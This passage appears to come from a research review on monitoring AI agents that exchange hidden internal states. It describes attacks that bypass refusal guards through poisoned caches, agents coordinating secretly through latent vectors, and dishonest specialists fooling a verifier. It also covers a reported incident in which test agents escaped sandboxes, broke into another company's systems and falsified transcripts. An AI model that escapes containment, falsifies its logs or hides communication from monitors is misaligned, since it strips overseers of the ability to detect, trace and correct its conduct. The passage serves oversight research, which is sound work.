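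The guard brought the refusal readings back to about their native level, and harmful answers fell too. But when the attacker retrained the source to get past the guard, the readings stayed high and the target still complied. The cache made the target begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, and the target continued from there. A strong refusal signal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.

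That result is more encouraging for monitoring than for the guard, because a separate alarm based on the probe might have caught many of these requests even though the model answered them. Baser and colleagues used the probe to explain the attack and did not test it as an alarm. The averages don't show how many of these requests an alarm would have missed or how many harmless ones it would have flagged. The attacker also wasn't trying to lower the probe's reading.

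A refusal probe would also be poor at detecting planted instructions to do something harmless. Other methods check a model's activations for signs that such instructions have influenced it, but Baser and colleagues note that these methods also rely on the protected model processing the untrusted text itself.

*Beyond the Transcript* (2026) studies monitors designed for latent handoffs. In its setting, the sender passes on a single vector $\ell_s$, made from its last hidden state, which goes between two pieces of text in the receiver's input:

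$$E_{\text{recv}} = [E(x_{\text{recv}});\ \ell_s;\ E(x_a)].$$

Here $E$ looks up the embeddings of a text, $x_{\text{recv}}$ is the receiver's prompt, $x_a$ is an action it might take, and the semicolons join the parts. The receiver scores each possible action and picks one. An auditor with only the transcript can learn which action the receiver took, but not what the vector contributed to the choice.

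The paper considers agents that use the vectors to coordinate secretly on a harmful goal. Its monitor can inspect selected vectors and intervene on selected agents. It can learn what normal vectors look like without any examples of attacks, which matters because agents could develop a private code that no earlier attack used. As with other filters of this kind, the monitor could flag an honest message because it is unusual. Brito and Baquero make this point about specialists, whose caches may stand out because each has evidence that the others lack.

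Self-assessment has a different weakness. If an outside cache makes a model more willing to comply, it is still present when the model judges the conversation and could distort that judgement too. But self-assessment might reveal content that a text filter can't reach. Luo and colleagues found that a model could often convey the gist of a stolen cache when they asked it to repeat what came before. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe assessments of Claude's own conversations, but those did not involve a cache supplied by another party.

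### What outputs and actions still reveal

A monitor that checks answers doesn't depend on where the model's internal state came from. Dangerous instructions are equally visible whether a jailbreak, a poisoned cache or a faulty mapper caused them. Baser and colleagues measured harm with classifiers that judged finished answers. An operator could run similar classifiers on live output, but the classifiers would also need a low rate of false alarms.

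According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), people monitor a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. The monitor can then trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review.

This works best when the bad outcome is easy to recognise. It works much less well when an altered state produces a plausible mistake, such as the answer of 0 grams to the calorie problem or the wrong answers that followed a single flipped bit. A monitor would need the right answer to spot the error. Programs are an exception, because automatic tests can catch some mistakes that look correct.

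Output monitoring can also come too late. Many services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a user may read part of it before a classifier has enough text to flag it. An agent may send an email, make a payment or delete a file within seconds. The operator can hold such actions until a check is complete, but this slows the agent down. In a latent handoff, private information in the cache leaves the sender before the receiver has written anything that an output monitor could examine.

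An alarm about an answer also doesn't show what caused the problem. If a poisoned cache was responsible, the conversation log may contain only harmless text, and the cache will keep affecting other users until someone deletes it. To trace the cause, operators would need to record which stored states each answer used. In the experiments on colliding cache keys, a server log of this kind showed that the model had used the wrong file's state.

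Monitoring a model's written reasoning can give an earlier warning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's monitor for written reasoning wasn't running at the time. The company later reported that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

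Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their main evidence was a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. The investigators could not query the main model involved. Henry argues that reading its internal states might have provided evidence that was harder for the agents to edit, but acknowledges that the tools for reading them are still immature.

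### Should agents' messages stay readable?

The incident helps explain why many safety researchers want models to reason and communicate in text, which people can read, search and keep for later investigations. If the agents had exchanged caches instead of posting on a message board, the investigators would have had less to read.

Supporters of latent communication answer that writing text is slow and loses information. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a review of 18 works, concludes that neither text nor latent communication is always better. Exchanging internal states makes most sense when the agents are compatible and transferring a state takes fewer resources than the computation it replaces. Text remains valuable for oversight and for connecting different kinds of agents.

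Several proposals combine text with internal states. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes systems that add internal states to every written message, and others that send detailed reasoning as vectors but keep answers and decisions in text. Another proposal attaches a visible statement to each latent message wherever human oversight is needed. *Beyond tokens* describes hybrids as promising for communication between parties that don't fully trust each other.

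Brito and Baquero's team of specialists provides a test because each specialist sent a short written statement with its cache. With caches, the team gave more exact answers on the HiddenBench puzzles than with text alone, and the average score for partly correct answers rose from 0.369 to 0.486. The second difference has stronger statistical support. The larger Qwen3-8B also improved. The statements were short, so writing them did not cancel out the time saved.

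The statements largely failed as a means of oversight because the verifier reading them could barely distinguish honest specialists from dishonest ones. Asif and colleagues found a similar gap for privacy. Caches still revealed secrets that agents had learned to keep out of their writing.

Sealing the statement and the cache together in a manifest shows that the sender issued both, but not that the statement matches the cache.

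The difficulty may be partly unavoidable. If a cache contains only what the model would compute from the accompanying text, the receiver can filter the text and recompute a random sample of caches to check that they match. The cache then saves time but adds no information. If the cache contains information that the text leaves out, the text is an incomplete record of what the receiver used, and an auditor can learn less from it the more the cache adds.

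This makes the hybrid proposal more convincing for speed than for accuracy. How easy a hybrid is to audit also depends on who writes the text. When one company runs all the agents and keeps the full text behind every cache, a hybrid can be fast and reasonably easy to audit, but a short statement from an untrusted partner is only the partner's own account.

Written messages can mislead too, because an agent can lie in them and a model's written reasoning may omit what led to its decision. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops, and the results for Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that this has begun. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, requiring text will reveal less about their reasons.

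Even a dishonest written message can be useful to an auditor. When agents communicate only in text, and the receiver processes that text itself, the log contains everything the sender passed on, including any lies. A filter can check the text before the receiver processes it, and an investigator can later compare it with the evidence.
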